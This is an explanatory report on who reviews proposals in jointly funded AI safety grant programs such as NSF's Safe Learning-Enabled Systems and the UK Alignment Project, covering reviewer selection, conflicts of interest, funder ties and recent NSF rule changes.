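# Who Reviews Proposals in Jointly Funded AI Safety Grant Programs

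## Who decides in a jointly funded grant program

A research grant program is a competition in which a funder publishes a call, researchers send in proposals, experts judge them, and the funder pays for the ones it picks. Several programs in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, are jointly funded by governments, companies and philanthropies. These co-funders contribute money, computing power or staff, and one body usually runs the competition for the rest.

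Two programs will come up often. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds much of American university research, opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. NSF's partners were Good Ventures, the foundation of donors Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that recommended $5 million for the program. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. The project's first backers included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the foundation Schmidt Sciences, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

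The people who judge the proposals mostly stay anonymous. Under the National Science Foundation's 2023 call for proposals for the program, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, applicants receive the full text of their reviews without the reviewers' names. The review procedure is easier for outsiders to see, so this section starts there.

### From call to award

The funders' staff make some of the decisions before anyone applies, because they write the call, which sets the eligible topics. Reviewers cannot save a proposal that the call excludes. NSF ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries. Software and hardware security could qualify for the Alignment Project if the work bore on AI safety and security risks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent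 World*, a 2026 call on the safety of many interacting AI agents, credits three documents as its inspiration. They were written by three partners in the call: Google DeepMind, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and the Cooperative AI Foundation itself.

Once a proposal arrives, program staff decide whether the applicant qualifies, based on facts rather than the merit of the idea. For the Alignment Project, staff checked legal registration and finances. They also required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host institution, which kept most doctoral students from leading a bid. NSF told applicants that it would return a proposal without review if it lacked any of four required sections.

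Reviewers then do a first reading, sometimes of a short version of the proposal. The Alignment Project asked for an expression of interest, with a problem statement of at most 500 words. The UK AI Security Institute assigned a Research Sponsor, an expert, to screen these first-stage applications and help shortlisted applicants improve theirs. The criteria were relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capacity of the team. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications and a shortlist of 101, so roughly seven in eight proposals were rejected before the formal panel began its work. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, also from the institute, does not make clear who approved the shortlist.

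Over the next three or four weeks, the sponsors helped the remaining teams with methods, risks and budgets. The sponsors did not sit on the panel that judged the resulting proposals. The institute said it was worried about "advocacy bias", meaning that someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal will want it to win.

Expert reviewers advise on full proposals. They may work alone and send in a rating and written comments, meet as a group, or do both. At NSF, a program officer employed by the agency chooses the reviewers, weighs their advice and recommends awards. The officer and usually three to ten people from outside the agency read each proposal. The officer has to consider the outside reviewers' scores but does not have to follow them.

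Who makes the final decision varies by program. At NSF, the program officer makes a recommendation, a division director acts on it, and only a grants officer can commit money. In the Alignment Project, a panel made recommendations and a Selection Board decided. Under ARIA's (2024) rules for its own funding, programme directors consider the whole portfolio when they make the final selection recommendations, so a strong proposal can presumably lose to one that fills a gap.

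Another UK program, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, provides the clearest published example of separating advice from the final decision. It supports research on protecting infrastructure and institutions from AI-related failures. *Strengthening AI resilience*, by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that more than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, assessed the remaining applications, and the institute itself chose 20.

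Formally, the institute made the decisions and everyone else advised. But the external reviewers also decided a great deal, because they removed more than 200 applications before the institute made its selection. The last stage mattered too, since only about one in four shortlisted proposals passed it. The Alignment Project accepted a much larger share at that stage, awarding 60 grants from 101 full proposals.

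The co-funders' role in this sequence also varies. NSF let its philanthropic partners observe the review but made the decisions itself. In the Alignment Project, each funder could score applications by its own criteria, though OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its later $7.5 million contribution did not influence the selection process. In the multi-agent call, the joint funders themselves consider the applications.

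### Pools, panels and boards

The reviewer pool can mean everyone a program could call on to judge proposals in a round, or only those it did call on. The two groups can differ greatly, since an agency may keep a long list of experts and use a few dozen of them. A panel is the group of reviewers who assess a particular set of proposals together. A selection board makes the funding decisions after reviewers have scored the proposals. Programs don't always use these terms consistently. When the UK institute announced its Alignment Project awards, it credited "expert reviewers and a moderation board" without explaining whether the moderation board was the Selection Board under another name.

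An advisory board is a group of experts who guide a program and may or may not score proposals. The Alignment Project announced a board of seven. Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser have both won the Turing Award. Zico Kolter, Andrea Lincoln and Marcelo Mattar hold university posts, Buck Shlegeris runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. The UK government described the project as "guided" by this board, but the announcement doesn't mention members reading proposals or voting on them.

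People the institute did not name very probably did most of the reading, rather than the seven advisers. If each of the 101 full proposals had needed three readers, the seven would have had to read more than 40 each, on top of their ordinary jobs. A list of famous advisers shows whose guidance a program sought, but it is poor evidence of who scored the proposals.

Confusing advisers with reviewers can raise suspicions that the evidence does not support. One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. Bengio would have had a clear conflict of interest if he had scored LawZero's proposal, but the connection is much weaker if he only advised on the project's direction. The institute did not name the people who judged the proposal, and nothing in its announcement suggests that Bengio was among them.

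### The four groups of reviewers

Agency program officers work for the government body that runs a program. They influence a funding round both by reading proposals themselves and by choosing the outside readers.

Academics review for a short time and then go back to their own research. Many apply to the same programs in other years.

Company researchers work for AI developers and other technology firms. Some of those firms are co-funders.

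The fourth group comes from philanthropic networks, meaning the staff, advisers, regranters and grantees connected to a philanthropic funder. A regranter gives away part of a funder's money on their own judgment. The groups overlap, since a professor with a foundation grant is both an academic and part of that foundation's network.

### Conflicts of interest and funder ties

A conflict of interest is a link between a reviewer and an applicant that a program's rules either require the reviewer to declare or treat as disqualifying. Typical cases are a shared employer or a recent joint paper. A funder tie is a documented link between a reviewer and a co-funder, such as a grant, a job or an advisory post, within a stated number of years.

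A reviewer can easily have a funder tie without a conflict of interest, or the reverse. A professor whose laboratory depends on a co-funder's grants has a funder tie but no conflict when reviewing a stranger's proposal. Another professor, who has never taken money from any co-funder, has a conflict if a former student is among the applicants.

Programs have rules for conflicts of interest. NSF made applicants list everyone on the project, including unpaid collaborators, so that its staff could manage the choice of reviewers. The UK institute promised to consider conflicts from the first stage onwards. At ARIA, a programme director with a real or perceived conflict loses access to the proposal, and a colleague leads its evaluation. NSF also barred its co-funders' employees from taking any part in a proposal, but this rule treated them as possible applicants and does not cover an outside reviewer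 who holds a co-funder's grant.

A conflict of interest can tilt a decision toward one applicant. A reviewer's tie to a funder may have no effect, but if it does, it would more likely shift the whole ranking toward the sort of research the funder already likes, without making any single score look odd. Some ties will turn up in any competent pool of reviewers, because foundations try to support capable researchers and agencies want them as reviewers.

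Whether a reviewer's link to an organization counts as a funder tie also depends on the program. Levine's job at Google DeepMind is not a funder tie in the Alignment Project, because Google DeepMind does not fund it. A reviewer with the same employer would have a funder tie in the multi-agent call, which Google DeepMind does fund.

### Why the makeup of the pool matters in AI safety

AI safety has fewer potential reviewers than a large discipline such as cell biology, where an agency could exclude everyone with a tie to a given foundation and still fill its panels. About 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organizations in 2025, though that figure leaves out many academics. A single call can also attract hundreds of teams, whose members would have a conflict of interest in reviewing their rivals' proposals.

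A few funders provide much of the money. The 2025 amounts listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory from a grantmaking platform, add up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving gave $409 million, or 72 percent. Many of the figures are best guesses, some money may appear twice, and the list leaves out most government spending. Coefficient Giving's share is smaller in the amounts Manifund expects for 2026, at roughly $1 billion of some $1.85 billion.

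Researchers often depend on several of these funders at once. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that its backers in 2025 included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund, which pools money from companies and philanthropies. Each of the four programs with private co-funders in the table below has received money from at least one of these backers. A FAR.AI scientist who reviewed proposals for any of the four would therefore work for an organization supported by one of that program's funders.

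The number of reviewers with ties to a foundation means little unless it is compared with how common those ties are among everyone competent to review for the program. If half of a panel has such ties, that is striking when only a tenth of the people qualified to serve have them, but unremarkable when half do.

Funders also disagree over which problems count as safety. The National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* lists 11 projects, including stress tests for self-driving software, monitoring for home robots and work on power systems. Only a couple deal with generative AI like ChatGPT. The Alignment Project funded economists to study rules and incentives for AI systems, and a Stanford team to make model training more predictable. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners argue that work on the safety of individual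 models isn't enough once agents from different owners interact.

All of these readings of the word are defensible. A panel of control engineers and a panel of language-model researchers would probably rank the same proposals differently, even if no reviewer favored a friend.

### The programs

The sums in the table below are not directly comparable. NSF planned to award its $20 million over two years. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives a maximum for the multi-agent call, and the funders had announced no awards by November 1, 2026. The £27 million in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* is the amount awarded in the first round. The total for the industry-led fund comes from *AI Safety Fund*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association that leading AI developers founded. The table includes the Systemic AI Safety Grants because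 their review is well documented, although the institute named no company or philanthropy as a co-funder when it announced the awards.

| Program | Year opened | Funders | Sum | Who runs the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023 | NSF, Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures | $20 million planned | NSF |
| AI Safety Fund | 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; philanthropic donors including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn | Over $10 million | Meridian Institute administered the fund at first; Frontier Model Forum since 2025 |
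| Systemic AI Safety Grants | 2024 | UK AI Security Institute | 20 grants of up to £200,000 | Two UK public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK; the institute makes the final selection |
| Alignment Project | 2025 | UK, Canadian and Australian public bodies; companies including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI; philanthropies and investors including Schmidt Sciences | Over £27 million | UK AI Security Institute |
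| Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World | 2026 | Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA, Google.org | Up to $10 million | Schmidt Sciences manages operations; the joint funders consider applications |

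## NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems: agency reviewers with philanthropic observers

In Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF kept its private partners further from the scoring than the UK institute later kept the Alignment Project's funders. The published rules make clear that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review but not vote in it. It is harder to tell whether they informally influenced who reviewed the proposals or what those reviewers looked for.

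The program had two rounds, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF planned about nine awards in each round, worth up to $1.5 million apiece. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, a quarter of the planned total, and filed the grant under its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

### How NSF ran the review

The National Science Foundation listed four program officers as responsible for the program: Jie Yang, Anindya Banerjee, David Corman and Pavithra Prabhakar. They came from three divisions of its computing directorate.

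The officers chose the outside reviewers. Applicants could suggest people they thought well qualified and name people they would rather not have, but the officers could ignore both kinds of request.

NSF used its normal review procedure for the program and added philanthropic observers. Its general policy guide at the time contained the same rule for choosing reviewers, almost word for word.

Reviewers judged each proposal on NSF's two standard criteria: intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society). They also applied four criteria specific to this program, which required applicants to describe the parts of their system that learn from data, define safety, explain how they would establish it under stated assumptions, and show how they would test the result.

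The officers probably found many of their reviewers in software verification and robot control, where people do this kind of work professionally. The first round's large share of projects on vehicles, robots and power systems fits that guess, but it would fit equally well if most of the applicants came from those fields.

Once the reviews were in, NSF aimed for the division director to act on the program officer's recommendation within six months of the deadline.

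### What the philanthropies could see and do

Under the call, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures would "only observe the review process." They had access to the proposals and to review material such as panel summaries and reviews with the reviewers' names removed. The call gave them no power to score proposals and no veto.

Removing names from the written reviews may have only partly concealed the reviewers' identities from the observers, since a foundation employee who attended a panel meeting would have seen who was there. NSF did not specify in the call whether observing included attending meetings.

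NSF barred the philanthropies' employees from even writing letters of support for a proposal. Without this rule, an applicant could have shown reviewers an endorsement from one of the program's funders. A researcher whose income came from Open Philanthropy grants could still apply.

After the awards, NSF also shared information with both philanthropies from the annual and final reports that grant recipients had to file, which covered their results, publications and participants. This matters for anyone who later counts funder ties, because a professor might win an NSF award, come to Open Philanthropy's attention through the reports, and then receive a grant from it. That tie would be a result of NSF's decision and could not have caused it.

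The funders probably had their best chance to shape the program before any review, when the call for proposals was written. NSF described the program as building on the "joint goals" of all three organizations. It wanted researchers to prevent failures such as a system "competently achieving unintended objectives," a worry more typical of AI safety research than of control engineering. The call also invited work on interpreting the internal logic of trained models, another common interest of AI safety funders. One would expect both passages if Open Philanthropy had helped set the agenda, but NSF's own staff could have written them unprompted.

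### The informal routes

A funder with no vote could still affect a review by influencing who does it. Program officers find reviewers partly through people they know, and a philanthropy with AI safety specialists on its staff is an obvious place to ask for names. NSF did not forbid this in the call, which suggests that the officers were free to ask. But NSF did not describe there how the officers found reviewers, so the call is not evidence that they asked.

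Applicants' suggestions of reviewers could have had a similar effect without any action by the funders. If many applicants already belonged to Open Philanthropy's network, they would tend to suggest others in it, and they could ask officers to avoid its critics. The rule on suggestions shows that applicants could make such requests, but how often officers on this program followed them is unknown. Researchers have studied separately how reviewers suggested by applicants affect scores.

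Being watched might also change how panelists review. A panelist who hopes for a foundation grant has some reason to be careful in front of that foundation's staff, at least if the panelist knows they are present. The observers might also have affected the second round through what they learned in the first. If NSF met its six-month target for the May 2023 deadline, its partners had time to read the first reviews and comment on the choice of reviewers before the next proposals arrived. Both concerns are reasonable, but the call describes only what observers could see, not how they or the panelists behaved.

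Meetings are better documented. NSF required the researchers it funded to meet annually to discuss "scientific and policy issues" and encourage collaboration, and it told applicants to budget for the meeting. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a related one-day workshop at the University of Pennsylvania on February 26, 2025. The workshop brought the program's investigators together with a broader group of AI safety researchers, and the discussions led to a new research agenda.

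So at least one workshop took place and produced ideas about what the field should study next. Program officers could meet future reviewers at such a workshop, and funders could make their interests known. But this one came more than a year after the program's last deadline, so it could not have affected what applicants proposed. Any effect on reviewing would have been in later programs. Alur and colleagues' summary of the workshop does not mention staff from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures among the participants.

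The list of winners is a weak, indirect test of all these routes. The National Science Foundation's 11 first-round projects went to 15 institutions, all universities or university-affiliated. The University of Pennsylvania, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign each took part in two projects. No independent research nonprofit is on the list, although those in the United States were eligible and several of the best-known AI safety groups are nonprofits.

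The awards don't look like the choices of a philanthropic network picking its own members, but they are far from proof that this didn't happen. The announcement doesn't include the number of applicants or the names of those rejected, and few nonprofits may have applied. Open Philanthropy also funded university researchers, so a university grant could still have gone to someone in its network.

### What is known about the reviewers as a group

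The reviewers' names are confidential, so the next best evidence would be figures on the whole pool. Public records law determines whether anyone can obtain the names. According to NSF's call for proposals, the outside reviewers were experts in the proposals' fields, and staff tried to exclude people with conflicts of interest. The call doesn't give the number of reviewers, their employers or the share who had taken money from Open Philanthropy.

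NSF can check its reviewer pools without naming anyone. It periodically invites a Committee of Visitors, a group of outside experts, to examine a program's confidential files and consider, among other things, whether staff chose suitable reviewers and handled conflicts properly. These committees often cover whole divisions over several years, so they could easily overlook two rounds of a program shared by three divisions. Statistics on reviewers also tend to sort them by traits such as location and type of institution, which would not show who held a foundation grant.

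The National Science Board (2025), which oversees NSF, has recommended inviting reviewers from a wider range of industries, research institutions and regions. This suggests that its members found the agency's pool too narrow, though the recommendation covers all of NSF and doesn't address reviewers' ties to funders. In AI, following it could increase reviewers' ties to corporate funders, because many of the industry's experts work for a handful of companies, several of which now co-fund safety research.

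### How the rules have changed since the program closed

If an agency ran the same competition today, senior appointees would have to review the funding call and the awards. President Trump's August 2025 executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, requires this. Reviewers' recommendations are advisory under the order, as they already were at NSF, so the main change is that an award now needs approval from higher up.

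NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a December memo to staff, shows the order's effect on the agency's procedure. According to the memo, award recommendations still need a division director's agreement and then a final signoff from the agency's Chief Science Officer to ensure they comply with the order. The call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had no such step.

The same memo lowered the minimum number of reviews to two. NSF had previously required at least three for most proposals, and staff had to justify exceptions in writing. They no longer have to justify using only two. An NSF employee may write one of the two if requests to outsiders don't produce enough reviews, which the memo describes as a rare circumstance. The employee must have the right expertise and no conflict of interest, but can be the program officer handling the proposal.

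Program officers also gained more control over panels. They could already reject low-scoring proposals without discussion. Now they can also recommend an award without discussion if they think the individual reviews support it, and panelists can no longer insist on discussing a proposal the officer has set aside. Most panel summaries should now be no longer than five sentences, so a philanthropic observer who relied on them would learn much less than before.

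NSF attributed the changes to a backlog of proposals from a 43-day government shutdown, the loss of many staff, and the need to commit as much of its budget as possible by September 30, 2026. It also argued that program officers generally know enough to make a recommendation without three reviews. McKenzie (2026) reports in *FYI science policy briefs* that, according to critics, the agency may become worse at picking the best proposals with fewer reviewers.

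The smaller minimum allows smaller groups of outside reviewers, which expose fewer proposals to a reviewer with a funder tie but leave more proposals with no outside reviewer free of one. Suppose that 30 percent of qualified reviewers have a tie to some foundation, and that officers choose reviewers at random. With three outside reviewers, about 66 percent of proposals would get at least one reviewer with a tie, and about 3 percent would get three. With two reviewers, 51 percent would get at least one with a tie, and 9 percent would get two. With a single outside reviewer, 30 percent of proposals would get a reviewer with a tie and therefore have no outside reviewer without one.

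NSF's documents differ slightly on how far staff may replace outside reviewers. The public version of the rule is in NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025). Its summary, like the memo, allows one of the two reviews to be internal. But the sentence NSF added to its policy guide requires two reviewers and allows staff to serve as reviewers, without limiting them to one of the two reviews. Read literally, it would permit a review with no outsiders. The missing limit was probably careless drafting, since the memo calls external review a "hallmark" of the agency's process. According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies, NSF's biology directorate has described the minimum more strictly, as two external reviews.

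The division director's role is changing too. NSF announced a reorganization in December 2025. According to AERA's *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria* (2026), the agency is dissolving its divisions into clusters of smaller sections. Directorate heads now report to the Chief Science Officer.

NSF has been rewriting its whole policy guide. In slides from July 2026, NSF (2026) planned to start using the new guide by the early or middle part of the fiscal year that began in October. The first draft borrowed from a rule that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had proposed in May for all federal grants. Van Deelen (2026) reports in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that the rule would let political appointees approve awards and let agencies end active grants when agency priorities change.

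NSF received more than 3,200 comments on its draft and removed the provisions that matched OMB's proposal (Knott, 2026, *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*). The revised draft reaffirms the agency's established review process and sends recommendations to a "supervisory senior scientist" from the program's leadership (FASEB, 2026, *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology*). The remaining arguments in early December were largely about international partnerships and security (McKenzie, 2026, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*).

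The retreat may not last. Congress has stopped OMB from acting further on its rule until December 11, 2026, and Knott reports that NSF will consider related changes once OMB issues a final version. If the approval power survives, a political appointee could reject a proposal that the outside reviewers and the program officer all supported.

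## The Alignment Project and other programs whose funders take part in review

Some programs give their funders a larger role in review than NSF gave its philanthropic partners, who could observe but not vote. In the Alignment Project, funders could score applications by their own criteria, and in the 2026 multi-agent call the funders consider the applications themselves. The AI Safety Fund planned to put experts from AI companies on an advisory committee.

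The Alignment Project is the best publicly documented of these programs, because the UK AI Security Institute published the project's rules in 2025 and an account of the round in February 2026.

### Screening by Research Sponsors

Funders could get involved before anyone judged the proposals. Applicants had to agree to give the UK AI Security Institute and its partners any information they needed for background checks, and the institute and its partners reserved the right to remove applications that failed. The checks covered matters such as finances and legal registration, so they left little room for judging the science. But they suggest that funders could see who the applicants were well before the formal panel began its work.

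Research Sponsors then judged the eligible applications. Applications closed at the end of September 10, 2025, and the institute planned to announce the shortlist about a week later. With 20 sponsors, each would have had more than 40 applications to judge. Some must have arrived early, since applications opened on July 30, and the institute may have missed its target date. Still, a sponsor with this workload would probably rely partly on quick signals, such as a familiar topic or a known name. Names were easy to check because the form had fields for a link to the lead applicant's career history and for the team's five most relevant research outputs.

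The institute told applicants that approval was less likely without evidence of relevant expertise and of work successfully delivered. It also said it welcomed people new to the subject. A hurried reviewer would find it hard to balance those two aims.

Answering a question at a webinar, the UK AI Security Institute said it would shortlist proposals based on "the likelihood of funding success." Taken literally, this means that sponsors judged whether a proposal was good and also predicted whether the people at the next stage would fund it. A sponsor who believed that the funders disliked a line of research might then have dropped proposals on it before any funder read them. But the phrase may just have been a loose way of saying "quality," and the formal criteria contain nothing like it.

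Most of the sponsors were probably staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which often called them "AISI Research Sponsors" and later credited "our team" with helping the shortlisted applicants. AISI has not named the sponsors. It says its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI, which became a co-funder in 2026, but it's unknown whether any of these alumni served as sponsors.

A sponsor's job could continue long after the shortlist. The institute expected sponsors to hold regular calls with the funded teams, typically monthly, and it tied payments to reports on milestones. So the person who picked a proposal might also help write the final version and then supervise the work. That gives sponsors a good reason to avoid weak teams, and perhaps also to prefer projects close to their own interests.

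Applicants had little chance to challenge a sponsor's judgment. Shortlisted teams could write to the program's mailbox if they had a concern about their sponsor. Applicants rejected at the first stage got no individual feedback, so they couldn't tell whether a sponsor had found a flaw in the method or didn't think the problem mattered.

### The panel and the Selection Board

Under the 2025 rules, the Selection Board made the funding decisions on the panel's advice. At the webinar, the institute instead said that "the review committee" made the final decision, probably meaning the same board. The institute's 2025 documents don't list the members of either body or explain how it would choose them.

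A proposal had to pass all five criteria, so a panel that thought an idea was brilliant but unlikely to produce usable results should have turned it down.

Reviewers from different backgrounds would apply some of the criteria differently. To judge whether a proposal was actionable, they had to consider how the research fitted the needs of industry or regulators, and an engineer at an AI company would have different needs in mind from a civil servant. An innovative proposal had to go beyond "incremental improvements" to existing work, and a specialist who knows that work will recognise small improvements that an outsider would think were major. The institute wanted ideas from fields that had never considered alignment, so many proposals must have reached reviewers who knew little about at least half of the subject.

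### Separate scoring by the funders

The institute wrote in its application guidance that each funder in the coalition could review and score applications by its own criteria. In its answers to applicants' questions, however, it wrote that only "certain funders" might apply additional scoring methods. It did not give the funders' criteria in either place, so applicants could not write for them, and it did not explain how it would combine a funder's score with the panel's.

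The board could have collected all the scores and drawn up one joint list, or each funder could have chosen which approved projects to pay for.

Several other rules make more sense if funders helped choose projects. The funding agreement was to be between the host institution and "the funder(s)." The recommended project length was four to six months if the institute funded the project directly, and six to 24 months for the program in general. Publication restrictions could also vary by funder. Someone had to match projects to funders, and the funders probably had a say in that.

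Suppose the panel rated two proposals equally, one to improve the monitoring of language models and one to study how governments should regulate the companies that build them. On a joint list, they would have the same chance of funding. If funders chose individually, the AI companies in the coalition might prefer the monitoring project. The regulation project could still get public money, but it would have fewer potential backers. Nothing in the institute's account of the round suggests that any funder behaved this way.

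Another possible explanation for the separate scoring is that the "certain funders" with extra scoring methods were mainly investors. The Alignment Project offered businesses venture capital in exchange for a share of the company, and only some funders would accept applications from businesses. An investor has to judge whether a company can make money, which the five criteria don't cover. If the rule was mainly for these investors, it had little to do with the grants to universities and nonprofits.

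### What the institute reported afterwards

The UK AI Security Institute briefly described the completed round when it announced the awards in February 2026. Its description broadly matches the rules, but uses different names and omits the funders' scoring.

| Step | Rules in 2025 | Account in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First screening | Research Sponsors | The institute, without naming a role |
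| Help for shortlisted teams | Research Sponsors | "Our team" |
| Review of full proposals | A panel independent of the sponsors | Expert reviewers and a moderation board |
| Funding decision | Selection Board | No decision-maker named |
| Funders' own scoring | Allowed | Not mentioned |

In British research funding, moderation usually means reconciling the scores of reviewers who mark more or less harshly. If the institute used the word in this sense, expert reviewers probably read the proposals separately, and the board then compared their scores and settled a ranking. The board would have done some of the work that the 2025 rules gave to the panel, and perhaps the Selection Board's work as well. This change would matter to anyone studying the reviewers, because one confident member can sway a panel that meets but not reviewers who read separately, and because the board's members would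 now settle disagreements.

The announcement doesn't mention funders scoring proposals, but that is weak evidence that they didn't. The rules allowed funders to score proposals but didn't require it, and an announcement meant to celebrate 60 awards would probably leave out such details either way.

The program started with about £15 million. By the time of the announcement, it had gained another £12 million and new partners, including OpenAI (£5.6 million), Microsoft, an Australian government department, and several philanthropies and investors. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average award was £450,000. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, and OpenAI's contribution would cover 12.

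So the late money may well have decided whether many of the projects got funded, even if none of the new partners read any proposals. This fits OpenAI's statement that it did not influence the selection process, because a donor can increase the number of winners without changing how proposals are ranked. The estimate is rough, since the total may include computing credits and the institute might have responded to a smaller budget by making smaller grants rather than fewer.

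Only new partners that committed their money before the funding decisions could have affected the scores. They would have had the same right to score proposals as the rest of the coalition, whether or not they used it. The institute had planned to tell applicants the results by November 19, 2025, but the announcement doesn't include the dates when the new partners committed their money.

The institute said in February that applications for another round would open in the summer. It has since said it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A second round would have shown whether funders still scored proposals.

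### The advisory board and its links

The UK AI Security Institute says the seven advisers' role is to "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. If they did so before the call opened, they could have influenced what reviewers later considered relevant without seeing any proposals themselves.

Some advisers have clear preferences. In their published endorsements of the project, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln both praised its interest in provable guarantees, meaning mathematical proof that a system will behave as intended. Marcelo Mattar argued for cognitive science. The winning projects include work in both mathematics and cognitive science. But the institute presumably chose advisers who suited its existing priorities, so this match is only weak evidence that the advisers influenced the awards.

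Two of the advisers have links that the institute's short descriptions of them leave out. Yoshua Bengio is described as a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, but he also founded LawZero, which won a grant. Zico Kolter is described as head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, but he also sits on the board of OpenAI. Both links are public, and the institute itself named Bengio as LawZero's founder when it announced the grant.

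LawZero's project is an AI system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system keeps track of where its information came from and how far to trust it. The institute gave the project as the first of three examples of the research it was funding.

The institute's description of the board lists no role for its members in judging proposals and no instance of anyone withdrawing from a decision. The lack of listed withdrawals is hard to interpret, because advisers who never see proposals would have no decisions to withdraw from.

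Advice about priorities is harder to regulate. An adviser who thinks AI systems should explain their reasoning will recommend research on that, and an organization the adviser founded may then be a strong candidate. The institute's rule on conflicts of interest applies from the first stage of assessment, so it may not cover advice given before anyone had applied. Nothing suggests that Bengio shaped the priorities with LawZero in mind, and LawZero would be a plausible candidate for almost any alignment fund.

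Kolter's link is different because OpenAI gave money and does not appear among the applicants. OpenAI was not a backer when the institute launched the project in July 2025 and named him as an adviser. The link arose when the company joined the coalition, and the announcement of the awards also made its £5.6 million contribution public. The link therefore matters less for the first round than it would for a later one, at least if OpenAI joined after the main decisions. If Kolter had reviewed proposals in a later round, he would have had a tie to a funder, though not necessarily a conflict of interest with any applicant.

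The institute could clear up both cases with a sentence or two on whether advisers saw any proposals and, if so, who stepped aside.

### The AI Safety Fund

An outside organization, the Meridian Institute, first managed the AI Safety Fund (AISF). When the Frontier Model Forum announced the fund in 2023, it planned for the institute to have support from an advisory committee that would include independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience.

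Company experts on a committee like this could suggest topics, pointing out which tests would be useful and which their firms have already run. They could also score proposals, which would give them a direct say in who gets to study their employers' products. The plan called the committee advisory, but that doesn't rule out scoring, since NSF's outside reviewers are formally advisers too.

AISF later issued *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), a December call for research on testing AI agents. In it, the fund described itself as independent of its funders and promised that critical views of them would not stop a proposal from winning. Projects could last up to a year and cost up to $500,000, and they had to focus on frontier models (the most capable available) and the products built from them.

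The promise mattered because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all build or sell such models, so the fund was paying people to look for faults in its donors' products. But a promise not to exclude critics does not guarantee full independence, because a fund can welcome critical applicants and still choose topics that its donors find comfortable.

AISF also required applicants to be eligible under a conflict-of-interest policy. The usual definition of a conflict, a link between reviewer and applicant, doesn't cover reviewers whose employer makes the product being tested, which is an important gap here. For example, an OpenAI researcher could review a stranger's proposal to test whether OpenAI's agents leak private data. The reviewer would have no link to the applicant, but OpenAI would look bad if the test found a leak. The same reviewer might rate a proposal to test a rival's agents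 too highly. A good policy for this fund would consider whose products a project tests as well as who wants to run it.

Company experts know how the products work. Without any input from them, an outside academic might approve a test that can't be run, or one that a developer has already done privately. A company expert could answer factual questions about a proposal without scoring it.

Applicants could also choose whether to let the fund share their materials with other potential funders, some of whom may support the same program. Sharing gives a rejected proposal a second chance at funding.

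The fund claimed to be independent in 2024, when the Meridian Institute still managed it. The Frontier Model Forum took over management in 2025, so a company unhappy about a grant can now complain to an association it helped to found, whereas before it would have had to complain to an outside organization.

The change doesn't show that the companies influence awards. The forum may have kept the same reviewers and conflict policy, and the fund's philanthropic donors have reasons to object if it became too lenient toward AI companies. But the forum has a greater need than Meridian did to show that the companies don't influence awards. It could publish the committee's membership and explain whether company experts see proposals about their own employers' models.

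Comparing awards from before and after the move would show little. A fund of this size, with grants of up to $500,000, makes too few awards for the comparison to detect anything but a drastic change. The topics also differ from call to call, so a drop in critical projects might only reflect a change of topic.

### The multi-agent safety call

Funders have the most direct role in the 2026 call on multi-agent safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation told applicants that the parties supporting the call would consider their proposals, and it mentioned no outside reviewers, panel or selection board. Schmidt Sciences manages operations, including the webinars and applicants' questions, and might also find reviewers, though the call doesn't mention this. The funders could consult outside experts without announcing it, as foundations often do.

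The funders evaluate proposals "holistically," considering scientific quality, likely impact, feasibility, the team, the cost and fit with the research agenda. Unlike in the Alignment Project, a proposal doesn't have to pass every test, so the funders can accept a weak budget or an inexperienced team if they like the idea. This gives them more freedom but makes their decisions harder to check afterwards.

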